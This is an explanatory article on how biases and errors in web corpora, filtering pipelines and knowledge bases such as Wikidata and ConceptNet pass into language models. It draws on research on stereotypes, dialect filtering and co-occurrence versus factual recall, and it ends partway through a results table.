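# How biases and errors in training text enter language models and affect search, conversation and recommendation

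## What a language model learns from text, and what counts as bias or noise

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants and many search and recommendation systems use such models. Developers train a model on a very large collection of text, the training corpus, which consists mostly of web pages, books and code. People wrote most of that text, and it contains their habits of description, their prejudices and their mistakes. Some of these end up in the model and reach its users. Models also have faults with other origins, and telling these apart from the faults that come from the text requires a fairly exact understanding of what training does.

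### From text to a trained model

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model might assign high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". To write a sentence, the system picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation.

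The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which in current systems are many billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm runs through passages of the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The parameters hold whatever the model learns about grammar, geography or nurses. The model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from the parameters alone, without looking anything up.

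Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, preferences or rewards. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank sample answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. A penalty discourages straying far from the base model, because without it training can produce gibberish that happens to score well. Post-training therefore starts from what the model learned in pretraining and is designed to stay close to it.

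Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged. For each question, the system fetches documents, or entries from a knowledge base (a database of facts stored as triples such as France, capital, Paris), and places them in the model's context. The model then predicts tokens as before. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) likewise describes an AI agent as a system that, at each step, takes in the interaction history, any retrieved information and its own earlier outputs, and produces the next token, action or choice. A wrong answer may therefore come from the parameters or from the retrieved text, and the two require different remedies.

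### Why training aims at the frequencies in the corpus

Pretraining adjusts the parameters so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Take a single context. Let q(w) be the share of cases in which token w comes next in the corpus, and p(w) the probability that the model gives it. The loss for that context is

L(p) = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token to which the model gave a high probability adds little to the loss when it turns up, and a token with a probability near zero adds a great deal. The full training loss averages this over all contexts in the corpus. Two lines show where the minimum lies:

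L(p) = −Σ q(w) log q(w) + Σ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)]

L(p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the text, so no change to the model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the corpus frequencies exactly.

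Suppose "the nurse said that" appears in 100 sentences of a corpus, followed by "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20. A perfect learner assigns "she" a probability of 0.8, which gives a loss of about 0.50, using natural logarithms. The loss is higher if a model understates or exaggerates the skew. It is 0.69 if the model gives "she" a probability of 0.5, and 0.54 if it gives 0.9. At a probability of 1 the loss is infinite, because "he" does occur and the model gave it a probability of zero.

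Real models do not reach this ideal because, as Saunshi and colleagues note, optimisation, data and what the model can represent are all limited. Their formal statement of this result also covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. Most long passages that users type are new, so the model must apply patterns from similar contexts, and the counting argument no longer determines its output. The problem is worst when a question concerns a person, group, language or date that the training data barely cover.

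The training loss does not measure truth or fairness. Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses, each statistically true in the present-day United States. Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They are likely to wear blue at work, which is a contingent fact that is acceptable to use as a clue. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be offensive to assume that any woman in a dress at a party is probably a nurse, whatever the statistics. For next-token prediction, all three are the same kind of regularity. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as developers now design them. The derivation above supports the premise for pretraining. The conclusion requires more evidence, because post-training and retrieval add information that the corpus frequencies lack, and only experiments can settle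 how much of the bias they undo. Resnik responds that the raters in post-training have biases of their own, and that the penalty for diverging from the base model limits any correction.

### Three references for one skew

Whether 0.8 is a biased probability for "she" depends on what it is compared with. The model has no skew relative to the corpus, since it reproduces the frequencies found there.

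Compared with the actual share of nurses who are women, the model has a small bias because it gives "she" too rarely. Women make up 85% of nurses worldwide, according to a World Health Organization report that The Week (2025) summarised, and 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. The model's figure is 5 percentage points below the first and nearly 8 below the second.

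Equal treatment is a third standard. The sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's sex, so treating men and women alike would mean giving each pronoun a probability of 0.5. The model's probability for "she" is 30 points too high by this standard. The same output matches the corpus but is too low compared with the share of women among real nurses, so an engineer who raises it towards that share moves it further from parity.

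Both of these outside standards have to be defined before they can be used. A world reference needs a place, a date and a definition. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women were 25.9% of surgeons in 2025 but 41.7% of "other physicians", so there is no single correct figure for a sentence about "the doctor". Equal treatment can mean an even split, or it can mean that the answer stays the same when a tester swaps a man's name for a woman's in an otherwise identical question.

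Research on fairness in statistical prediction has long separated two of these gaps. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" for social arrangements that people have reason to object to, which even perfectly accurate data may record. They argue that perfect crime records would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect how a society defines crime. Better sampling and measurement can reduce statistical bias, but societal bias may have no technical solution.

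*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested three programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. In US employment statistics, 38.5% of managers were women, but in a large body of web news, only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female. The three programs predicted no female managers. The text was therefore skewed relative to the world, and the outputs were more skewed than the text, which is called amplification. A tester who compared the outputs only with employment figures could not have told the two effects apart. These programs were older and simpler than today's language models.

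### Bias, noise and two kinds of harm

A bias is a systematic skew in data or outputs relative to a named reference. The term does not in itself imply that the skew is bad. Researchers have often used it more loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. Resnik formally defines a system as more biased the less its output depends on the particular input and the more it follows a prior inclination. This definition captures prejudgment well, and under it every useful learner has some bias. However, it does not identify the standard that a given output misses, which anyone tracing a skew back to its source needs to know.

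Noise means errors, contradictions and worthless text in the training data. The arithmetic of the nurse sentence applies to it too. Suppose 100 sentences complete the phrase "the capital of Australia is", 70 of them with Canberra and 30 with a wrong city. A perfect learner gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 0.3. If the 30 mistakes name 30 different cities, each city gets 0.01, far below Canberra's 0.7. If all 30 name Sydney, Sydney gets 0.3. A mistake that the data repeat consistently is called a coherent error. Bias and noise overlap, since a false and hostile claim about an ethnic group, repeated across many websites, is both.

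Blodgett and colleagues distinguish between harm from how a system portrays a group and harm from how it allocates resources or opportunities. Stereotyping is a harm of the first kind, and they define it as the spread of negative generalisations about a social group. Allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes things such as jobs, loans or medical referrals. A story generator that makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man stereotypes both sexes. A hiring tool that uses the same association to mark down a man applying for a nursing post causes him allocation harm.

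Evidence that a model has learned stereotypes is not evidence that it causes allocation harm, such as unfair decisions about jobs or loans. In the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 papers gave allocation harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many researchers measured associations between words and assumed that unfair decisions would follow. Blodgett and colleagues also object to this approach because stereotyping injures people even when no job or loan is at stake. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a category that is easier to test, unjustified differences in how well a model performs for different groups.

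### Stereotypes in word vectors, 2016–2017

The evidence that stereotypes pass from text into learned representations predates chatbots and came from word vectors. A word vector is a list of around 300 numbers that an algorithm computes for a word from the words found near it, so words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took vectors trained on Google News and used a program to generate 150 word pairs related as "she" is to "he". Ten crowd workers judged each pair, and at least five of them found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing and carpentry. Counting phrases would have misled the researchers, because "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse" (writers tend to leave the expected unsaid), yet the vector for "nurse" was closer to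 "female". *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft that became *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. Instead of reaction times, it used each word's average closeness to pleasant words minus its average closeness to unpleasant ones. In vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, flowers scored as more pleasant than insects by 1.50 standard deviations, and European American names as more pleasant than African American names by 1.41, where 2 is the maximum. The vectors also reflected facts about the world, since the association of 50 occupations with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the real share of women in them.

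Associations of this kind persist in far larger systems. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave chat models tasks such as assigning words about career or family to a man's or a woman's name. They scored the results from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotype. Across fifteen stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.589 when it answered directly and 0.181 when it first wrote out its reasoning. Llama 3.3 scored almost the same either way, at 0.462 and 0.461. These scores are evidence that the associations survive post-training, but they are poor evidence of how often the associations appear in ordinary use, because few users make such requests.

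### From data to users

A skew or an error in training text passes into a model's parameters, then into its outputs, and then to users. Writers, publishers and the people who assemble a corpus determine how often nurses appear in it as women and how often Sydney appears as Australia's capital. Pretraining encodes those frequencies in the parameters, and post-training changes the parameters again. The model then uses its parameters to respond to a particular question, with or without retrieved documents. The rule for picking tokens also affects the output. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8, a system that always picks the most likely token writes "she" every time. Users see the output as a ranked list of pages, a written answer, a piece of advice or a suggested product.

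A skewed answer is weak evidence of a skewed corpus, because raters' preferences or a faulty retrieved page can produce the same words. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one of these sources while holding the others fixed. A model's outputs can also become training data for the next model. Han and colleagues point out that this happens when people follow a system's suggestions and the platform retrains on the resulting records.

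## How skews and errors enter text corpora and knowledge bases

The frequencies that a model reproduces from pretraining depend on who writes web pages and which pages developers keep. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers discard most of what they take from it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion for its open model Olmo 3. Each step of this kind of reduction can favour some writers and subjects over others, often unintentionally.

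### Who writes the pages

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page in English, and classified three-quarters of them as belonging to businesses or other organisations. Among the individual owners, the largest group worked in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most of the sites that gave a location were American or British.

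*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar concentration in C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages sampled. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location probably exaggerates the gap, because many sites use data centres abroad. Lucy and colleagues, who took locations from the sites' own descriptions, rank India third.

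Google's patent archive contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so some of the English text was machine-translated. Some of the older patents also passed through text-recognition software, which misspells some words and drops others.

### Rules, language identification and quality scores

The first filters are simple rules that remove pages that are very short, repetitive or contain too many symbols. When Lucy and colleagues applied a widely used set of these rules, written for DeepMind's Gopher model, it removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% from legal ones. Product listings and captions contain little running prose, so subjects that people present mainly in pictures lose much of their text at this stage.

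Developers of English models also discard any page that a language-identification program does not score as English. Lucy and colleagues tested four such programs by removing the pages each scored lowest, and one program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Pages scored lower when they included a translation or named products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. All four programs scored Asian pages lowest even after the researchers allowed for subject and length. This filtering therefore removes English written in Asia as well as text in Asian languages.

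Quality filters score each page by its resemblance to text that the developers consider good, so the choice of that text affects which subjects remain. Lucy and colleagues trained one classifier on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages retained 43% of those by game developers, while removing the bottom tenth discarded 31% of those by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to research and film instead. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality models that Lucy and colleagues tested. For Olmo 3, the good examples were instructions, chat conversations and explanatory answers from Reddit, which probably favours pages that read like an assistant's reply.

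Automated filters can also skew a corpus against a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web pages in the English associated with white Americans and on pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

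### What the C4 blocklist removed

C4's developers deleted every document that contained even one word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, and the deleted documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed.

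In a sample of 100,000 documents the list had removed, only 31% belonged to clusters of mainly sexual text, while other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues also sorted documents by their most likely dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so on these subjects the list mostly removed what its users wanted removed.

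The dialect figures are less reliable than they look, because the classifier used to produce them was trained on tweets. Deas and colleagues applied the same classifier to C4 and had three native speakers of African American Language check samples of its output. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. A separate program does support the direction of the effect. It detects 17 grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "he at home", and found all of them less often after the blocklist was applied.

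The blocklist also explains only part of the shortage. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American Language made up 0.11% of documents before blocklist filtering and 0.07% after it, so most of the shortage came from who publishes online, what the crawler collected or the other filters. The remaining text is often a poor sample of it. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some were corporate marketing.

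Olmo 3's developers block spam and adult sites by web address, but researchers still study word lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the C4 word list and three other filters. Of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, though the researchers had deliberately filled the sample with cases on which automated systems disagreed.

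In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the same kind of word list deleted between 1% and 4.2% of the mentions of named entities, such as people and places, while filters that compare whole documents deleted between 11.2% and 44.6%. Quality filters left most of the toxic text in place, so they cannot replace a filter designed to remove harmful text.

### Duplicates and the mixing of sources

Removing duplicates directly changes how often text appears in a corpus. Olmo 3's developers first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the web documents left after earlier filtering. They then deleted near-copies, keeping the most recent version of each, and finally cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.

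Deduplication does not check whether pages are true, so it can make an error rarer or more common. In the earlier example, 70 sentences name Canberra as Australia's capital and 30 name Sydney. Suppose each sentence is a separate page. If the 30 Sydney pages are copies of one page and the 70 Canberra pages are all different, deduplication leaves one wrong page among 71, and the probability that a perfect learner assigns to Sydney falls from 0.3 to about 0.014. If the 70 Canberra pages are copies of one news agency report and the 30 Sydney pages are all different, that probability rises to about 0.97.

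Developers then decide how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on benchmarks and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. Code rose from 1.5% of the available tokens to 6.9% of the training mixture, and mathematical web pages from 0.4% to 2.6%, while general web pages fell from 87% to 76%. The team also repeats web pages with high quality scores several times. In the team's example, the lowest-scoring 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, which amplifies any preference built into the quality classifier. A dialect that the benchmarks do not test adds nothing to a mixture's score, and Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language.

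### What audits find in the text that remains

Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Positive words made up 73.2% of this total in paragraphs with "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". The 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles, so it depends on the choice of sources. A question-answering model trained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people, but Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused this.

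*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) audited the political leanings of C4 on 15 contested topics. The audit used a language model to label texts from the viewpoints of several assigned personas, then tested the differences statistically. The texts leaned left on social questions such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, and were fairly balanced on economic ones. These results depend on where the labelling model places the political centre, and using several personas reduces that dependence only if the model represents each viewpoint faithfully.

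*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that distinguishes mentions of a group from judgements about it, which word counts alone cannot do. A program searches for 97 keywords in ten classes such as religion, nationality and disability, and a small language model discards uses that do not refer to people, such as "blind date" or "Asian cuisine". Another small model labels each remaining sentence's regard, which is whether it describes the group positively, negatively or neutrally. The team used up to 100,000 sentences for each group, drawn from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl.

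To find the words tied to a group, they first computed a frequency score:

F(w, a) = p(w | a) / average of p(w | a) over all groups in the class

Here p(w | a) is the probability that word w occurs in a sentence that mentions group a. For "Arab", the top words included "Palestinian" and "Israeli", which are of little use for studying stereotypes. The team therefore added a second score for each kind of regard r:

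R(r, w, a) = p(r | w, a) / average of p(r | w, a) over the three kinds of regard

They ranked words by the smaller of the two scores, so a word ranked high only if it was both distinctive of the group and typical of either negative or positive descriptions. The negative list for "Arab" included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the positive list included "generosity" and "hospitality".

Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative descriptions, at over 20%, and "supremacist" and "racists" were prominent on their list. This is weak evidence that the web is most hostile to white people. Writers often omit traits they take for granted, writing "nurse" rather than "female nurse", so "white" probably appears disproportionately in text about racism. One sentence labelled negative reports that three white men attacked someone. The labels also come from a language model,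 Mixtral, so the small regard classifier's F1 score of 0.91, which combines missed and false detections, measures agreement with Mixtral rather than with human readers.

### Gaps and errors in knowledge bases

Volunteers edit Wikidata, the best-known open knowledge base, so its coverage depends on their interests and the data they can find. Simple software can catch a date in the wrong format, but it misses false statements that are correctly formatted. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) therefore used the edit history, among other signals, and found duplicate entries, faulty categories and missing statements.

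Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined entries for more than six million people. Women made up 28.71% of those with a stated gender, far below their share of the population. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites a finding that Wikidata reflects "real-world gender diversity" while Wikipedia amplifies the imbalance. These findings can both be true if the second compares Wikidata with the people whom other sources record as notable, most of whom are men.

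For ethnicity, missing statements are the larger problem, since fewer than 1.2% of the entries in Kronk's audit had an ethnicity statement. According to the review, white people make up 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of its scientists. Any such figure based on recorded ethnicity covers only about one person in a hundred, and editors may record ethnicity more often for some groups than for others.

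A fact can be missing even when Wikidata has entries for both of the things it connects. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of the television series *Decoupled* and its director, Hardik Mehta, whose entries have no statement linking them. Other statements become false when the world changes and nobody updates them. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses the term timeliness for how well a knowledge base keeps up with such changes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked a set of little-known facts from Wikidata and found that about 75% of the headquarters entries were out of date. Roku's was still Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. The share of outdated entries in Wikidata as a whole is probably lower, since more editors watch the entries on well-known subjects. Some fields are also ambiguous.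 For example, the "creator" listed for Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* was the foundry.

Commonsense knowledge bases record general beliefs about the world, and contributors can mistake a prejudice for such a belief. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, studied ConceptNet, which grew out of a project that collected statements from web users, and GenericsKB, which consists of sentences from websites. They gathered over 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences containing any of 329 words for professions, religions, origins and genders. One ConceptNet triple links "lawyer" to "dishonest". Depending on the measure, automatic classifiers labelled 3.4% to 4.5% of the ConceptNet triples and 36.5% to 38.6% of the GenericsKB sentences as favourable or hostile to the group mentioned. The number of statements per word ranged from zero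 to thousands.

The gap between the two resources is large enough that it would remain even with considerable measurement error, but the exact rates are unreliable because human labelers agreed with only about a third of the regard classifier's hostile labels.

### How knowledge bases reach models

Developers can turn triples from a knowledge base into sentences and add them to the training text. *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2020) converted the whole English Wikidata this way, and the resulting text improved question answering when a model could search it. Errors and gaps in the knowledge base carry over into the text. An outdated triple about Roku becomes a fluent sentence that places its headquarters in Los Gatos, and a missing triple produces no sentence. The generated text also states only direct relations, so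 it names a person's child and that child's child but never includes the relation "grandchild".

Models can also learn from triples without the triples being converted to prose. Mehrabi and colleagues examined COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained further on ConceptNet to generate new triples. It produced "(muslim, Causes, terrorism)" and "(mexican, Causes, poverty)". ConceptNet may not be the only source of these associations, since COMeT had already learned from ordinary text and retraining it without the triples that the classifiers had flagged raised the share of neutral output by less than one percentage point on the study's automatic measures.

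Knowledge bases can also be used to label text automatically, a method called distant supervision, to train relation extractors. These are programs that read a sentence and identify how two entities in it are related. According to *Making Efficient Use of a Domain Expert's Time in Relation Extraction* (2018), the method assumes that every sentence mentioning both entities of a triple expresses the relation in that triple, and that every triple absent from the knowledge base is false.

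*Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation* (2020) gives an example in which the first assumption fails. The knowledge base contains a triple linking Steve Jobs and Apple by the relation "founders". A program searches a corpus for sentences containing both names and finds "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985." It labels this sentence "founders", although the sentence describes a departure. Training on this label makes the extractor more likely to predict "founders" for sentences of the form "X left Y in 1985". If enough examples share this fault, the extractor will label another executive as a founder of a firm based on a sentence about his or her resignation.

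The second assumption turns gaps in the knowledge base into labeling errors. Wikidata does not link *Decoupled* to Hardik Mehta, so a sentence stating that Mehta directed the series would be labeled as an example of two entities that are not related as director and work.

Labels made by matching text to knowledge bases are often wrong. *NoiseBench* (2024) measured 31.3% noise in such labels, although they gave the types of entities, not the relations between them. *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues, 2015) also describes the training sets for relation extraction as highly noisy. The extractors it studies are used to fill knowledge bases, so a wrong label can lead to a false triple, which is then used to label more text. Scattered errors may partly cancel out over many sentences, but founders often leave their companies, so sentences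 about their departures are likely to be mislabelled repeatedly as statements that they founded them.

A system can also look up a triple when a user asks a question, so its answer depends on what the knowledge base contains at that moment. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* found two finale dates for *Designated Survivor*, May 16, 2018 in a table and June 7, 2019 in Wikidata. Each is correct for its time, because the series was renewed and had another season finale. If the triple is missing, the system has to search elsewhere, decline to answer or rely on the model's stored knowledge. If an editor corrects Roku's headquarters, the looked-up answer changes as soon as the system reads the new entry, but a model that learned the old address in pretraining keeps it until further training changes its parameters.

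## How words that appear together become stored associations

A language model stores the location of Roku's headquarters as a tendency to give "Los Gatos" a high probability in certain contexts, not as an entry that an editor could open. This tendency results from many small changes to the model's parameters.

### What one sentence does to the parameters

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token in the context, every layer computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of "The capital of Canada is" can carry traces of both "capital" and "Canada". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector x by an output vector u_w for each token w in the vocabulary,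 which gives that token a score:

s(w) = u_w · x

A higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the training sentence continues with "Ottawa" (counting it as one token), and the model had given "Ottawa" a probability of 0.2 and "Toronto" 0.5. To lower the loss, the score of "Ottawa" has to rise in proportion to 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and every other score has to fall in proportion to that token's probability, which is 0.5 for "Toronto". The training algorithm can reach the scores only through the parameters. It changes each output vector as follows:

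u_w ← u_w + η (y_w − p(w)) x

Here y_w is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others, and η is the learning rate, a small step size. The update moves the output vector of "Ottawa" towards the vector of this context and the output vector of "Toronto" away from it. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers and changes their parameters on the same principle.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained in this way as a function of its training examples. For the output vectors, this gives

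s(w) = s₀(w) + η Σᵢ (yᵢ(w) − pᵢ(w)) (xᵢ · x)

where i runs over all earlier training positions and s₀ is the score that the untrained output vectors would give. Each earlier context affects the present scores in proportion to its similarity to the present context. The sentence "The largest city in Canada is Toronto" therefore also raises the score of "Toronto" after "The capital of Canada is", to the extent that the two contexts have similar vectors.

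A single table of numbers can hold a whole set of such links. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a theoretical example, a matrix that stores how often each word u follows each word v:

W = Σ log π(u | v) · w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ

The sum runs over all pairs of words u and v, π(u | v) is the probability that u follows v, and w_E and w_U are the words' input and output vectors. If the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying W by the vector for "Canada" leaves almost only the terms for words that follow "Canada". W has no term for a relation such as "capital of".

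### Toronto, Ottawa and the simpler pattern

Averaged over every appearance of a context in the corpus, the push on a token's score is q(w) − p(w), where q(w) is how often the token follows that context and p(w) is the probability the model gives it. The push shrinks as the model's predictions approach the corpus frequencies, whatever pattern produces those predictions. The model can learn to link "Canada" and "Toronto" from any document that mentions both, whether it is about hockey, banking or flights. To learn which city is the capital, the model has to combine "capital" with "Canada", and it has fewer sentences to learn that combination from. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) attribute the model's learning co-occurrence before the relation to the fact that neural networks generally tend to learn simple patterns first. They argue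 that the simple pattern then keeps the model from learning the relation, because it has already removed most of the error that drives learning.

The usual illustration is a model that names Toronto as Canada's capital. It comes from *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023), where "Canada" appears 246 times with "Toronto" and 19 times with "Ottawa". Kang and Choi call the example hypothetical, though Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of how models answer. Kang and Choi also report a real error with the same two counts. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London instead of Detroit, and its training corpus contained 246 documents that mentioned Mitchell's name with London and 19 with Detroit. The model also named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, which appeared with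 Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the word it chose appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For facts whose correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, the figure was 95%, partly because almost any wrong answer then has a higher count. The other 62% of errors need a different explanation. Co-occurrence also produces many correct answers. Given a list of possible answers for each relation, a program that always picked the one that appeared most often with the subject got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did with the same list.

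Large models can give the right answer even when a wrong one is strongly associated with the subject. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested base models on 42 countries and US states, pairing each capital with the largest city, such as Springfield with Chicago for Illinois. They applied each model's output vectors to the vectors at every layer to get a provisional prediction at each stage. On average, GPT-2, the smallest model, gave the larger city a higher probability than the capital at every layer. OLMo 2 13B did so in its middle layers and then switched to the capital, while Llama 3.1 405B gave the capital the higher probability at every layer. When the wrong answer was a weaker competitor, such as Marseille for France, all three models gave the capital the higher probability throughout. These facts are well known,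 but Kang and Choi found that larger models, including GPT-4, still did worse on facts whose subject and answer seldom appeared together, although they had to use another model's corpus to estimate GPT-4's exposure.

### An experiment with invented countries

A model can name a real country's capital correctly because it has learned the relation, or it may have learned only the link between the words. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned existing models on these 40 facts, continuing the models' training on a small new set of text.

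The facts appear in two kinds of text, Narrative and Referencing. The Narrative text states each fact directly in ten phrasings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The Referencing text states it indirectly. In one type of Referencing passage, four cities each have a colour. Copperton is green, and the passage adds that the capital city of Andoria is green. The other passages are multiple-choice questions with a letter as the answer. The three other cities in each passage, the colours and the letters are random.

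The Referencing text still contains some co-occurrence, because Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while any other city appears in only some of them. But to complete the colour passages reliably with the right colour, the model has to connect Andoria to Copperton and Copperton to green.

Two ratios test what a model learned from each text. Let h be the country, r the relation "capital city", t the correct city and t′ another city:

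comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

The comparison ratio is the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" divided by the probability of another city, such as "Northbridge", in the same place. The negation ratio is the same probability of "Copperton" divided by its probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Suppose a model gives Copperton 0.9 in both sentences and Northbridge 0.01 in the first. Its comparison ratio is 90, but its negation ratio is 1 because "not" made no difference. A model that had learned the fact would score well above 1 on both. After training on the Narrative text, the LLaMA 3 and Gemma models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. After training on the Referencing text, both ratios were clearly above 1.

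The models then answered questions that required increasingly flexible use of the facts. LLaMA 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Test | Example | After Narrative text | After Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
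| Indirect reasoning | Does Copperton's famous animal run faster than Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

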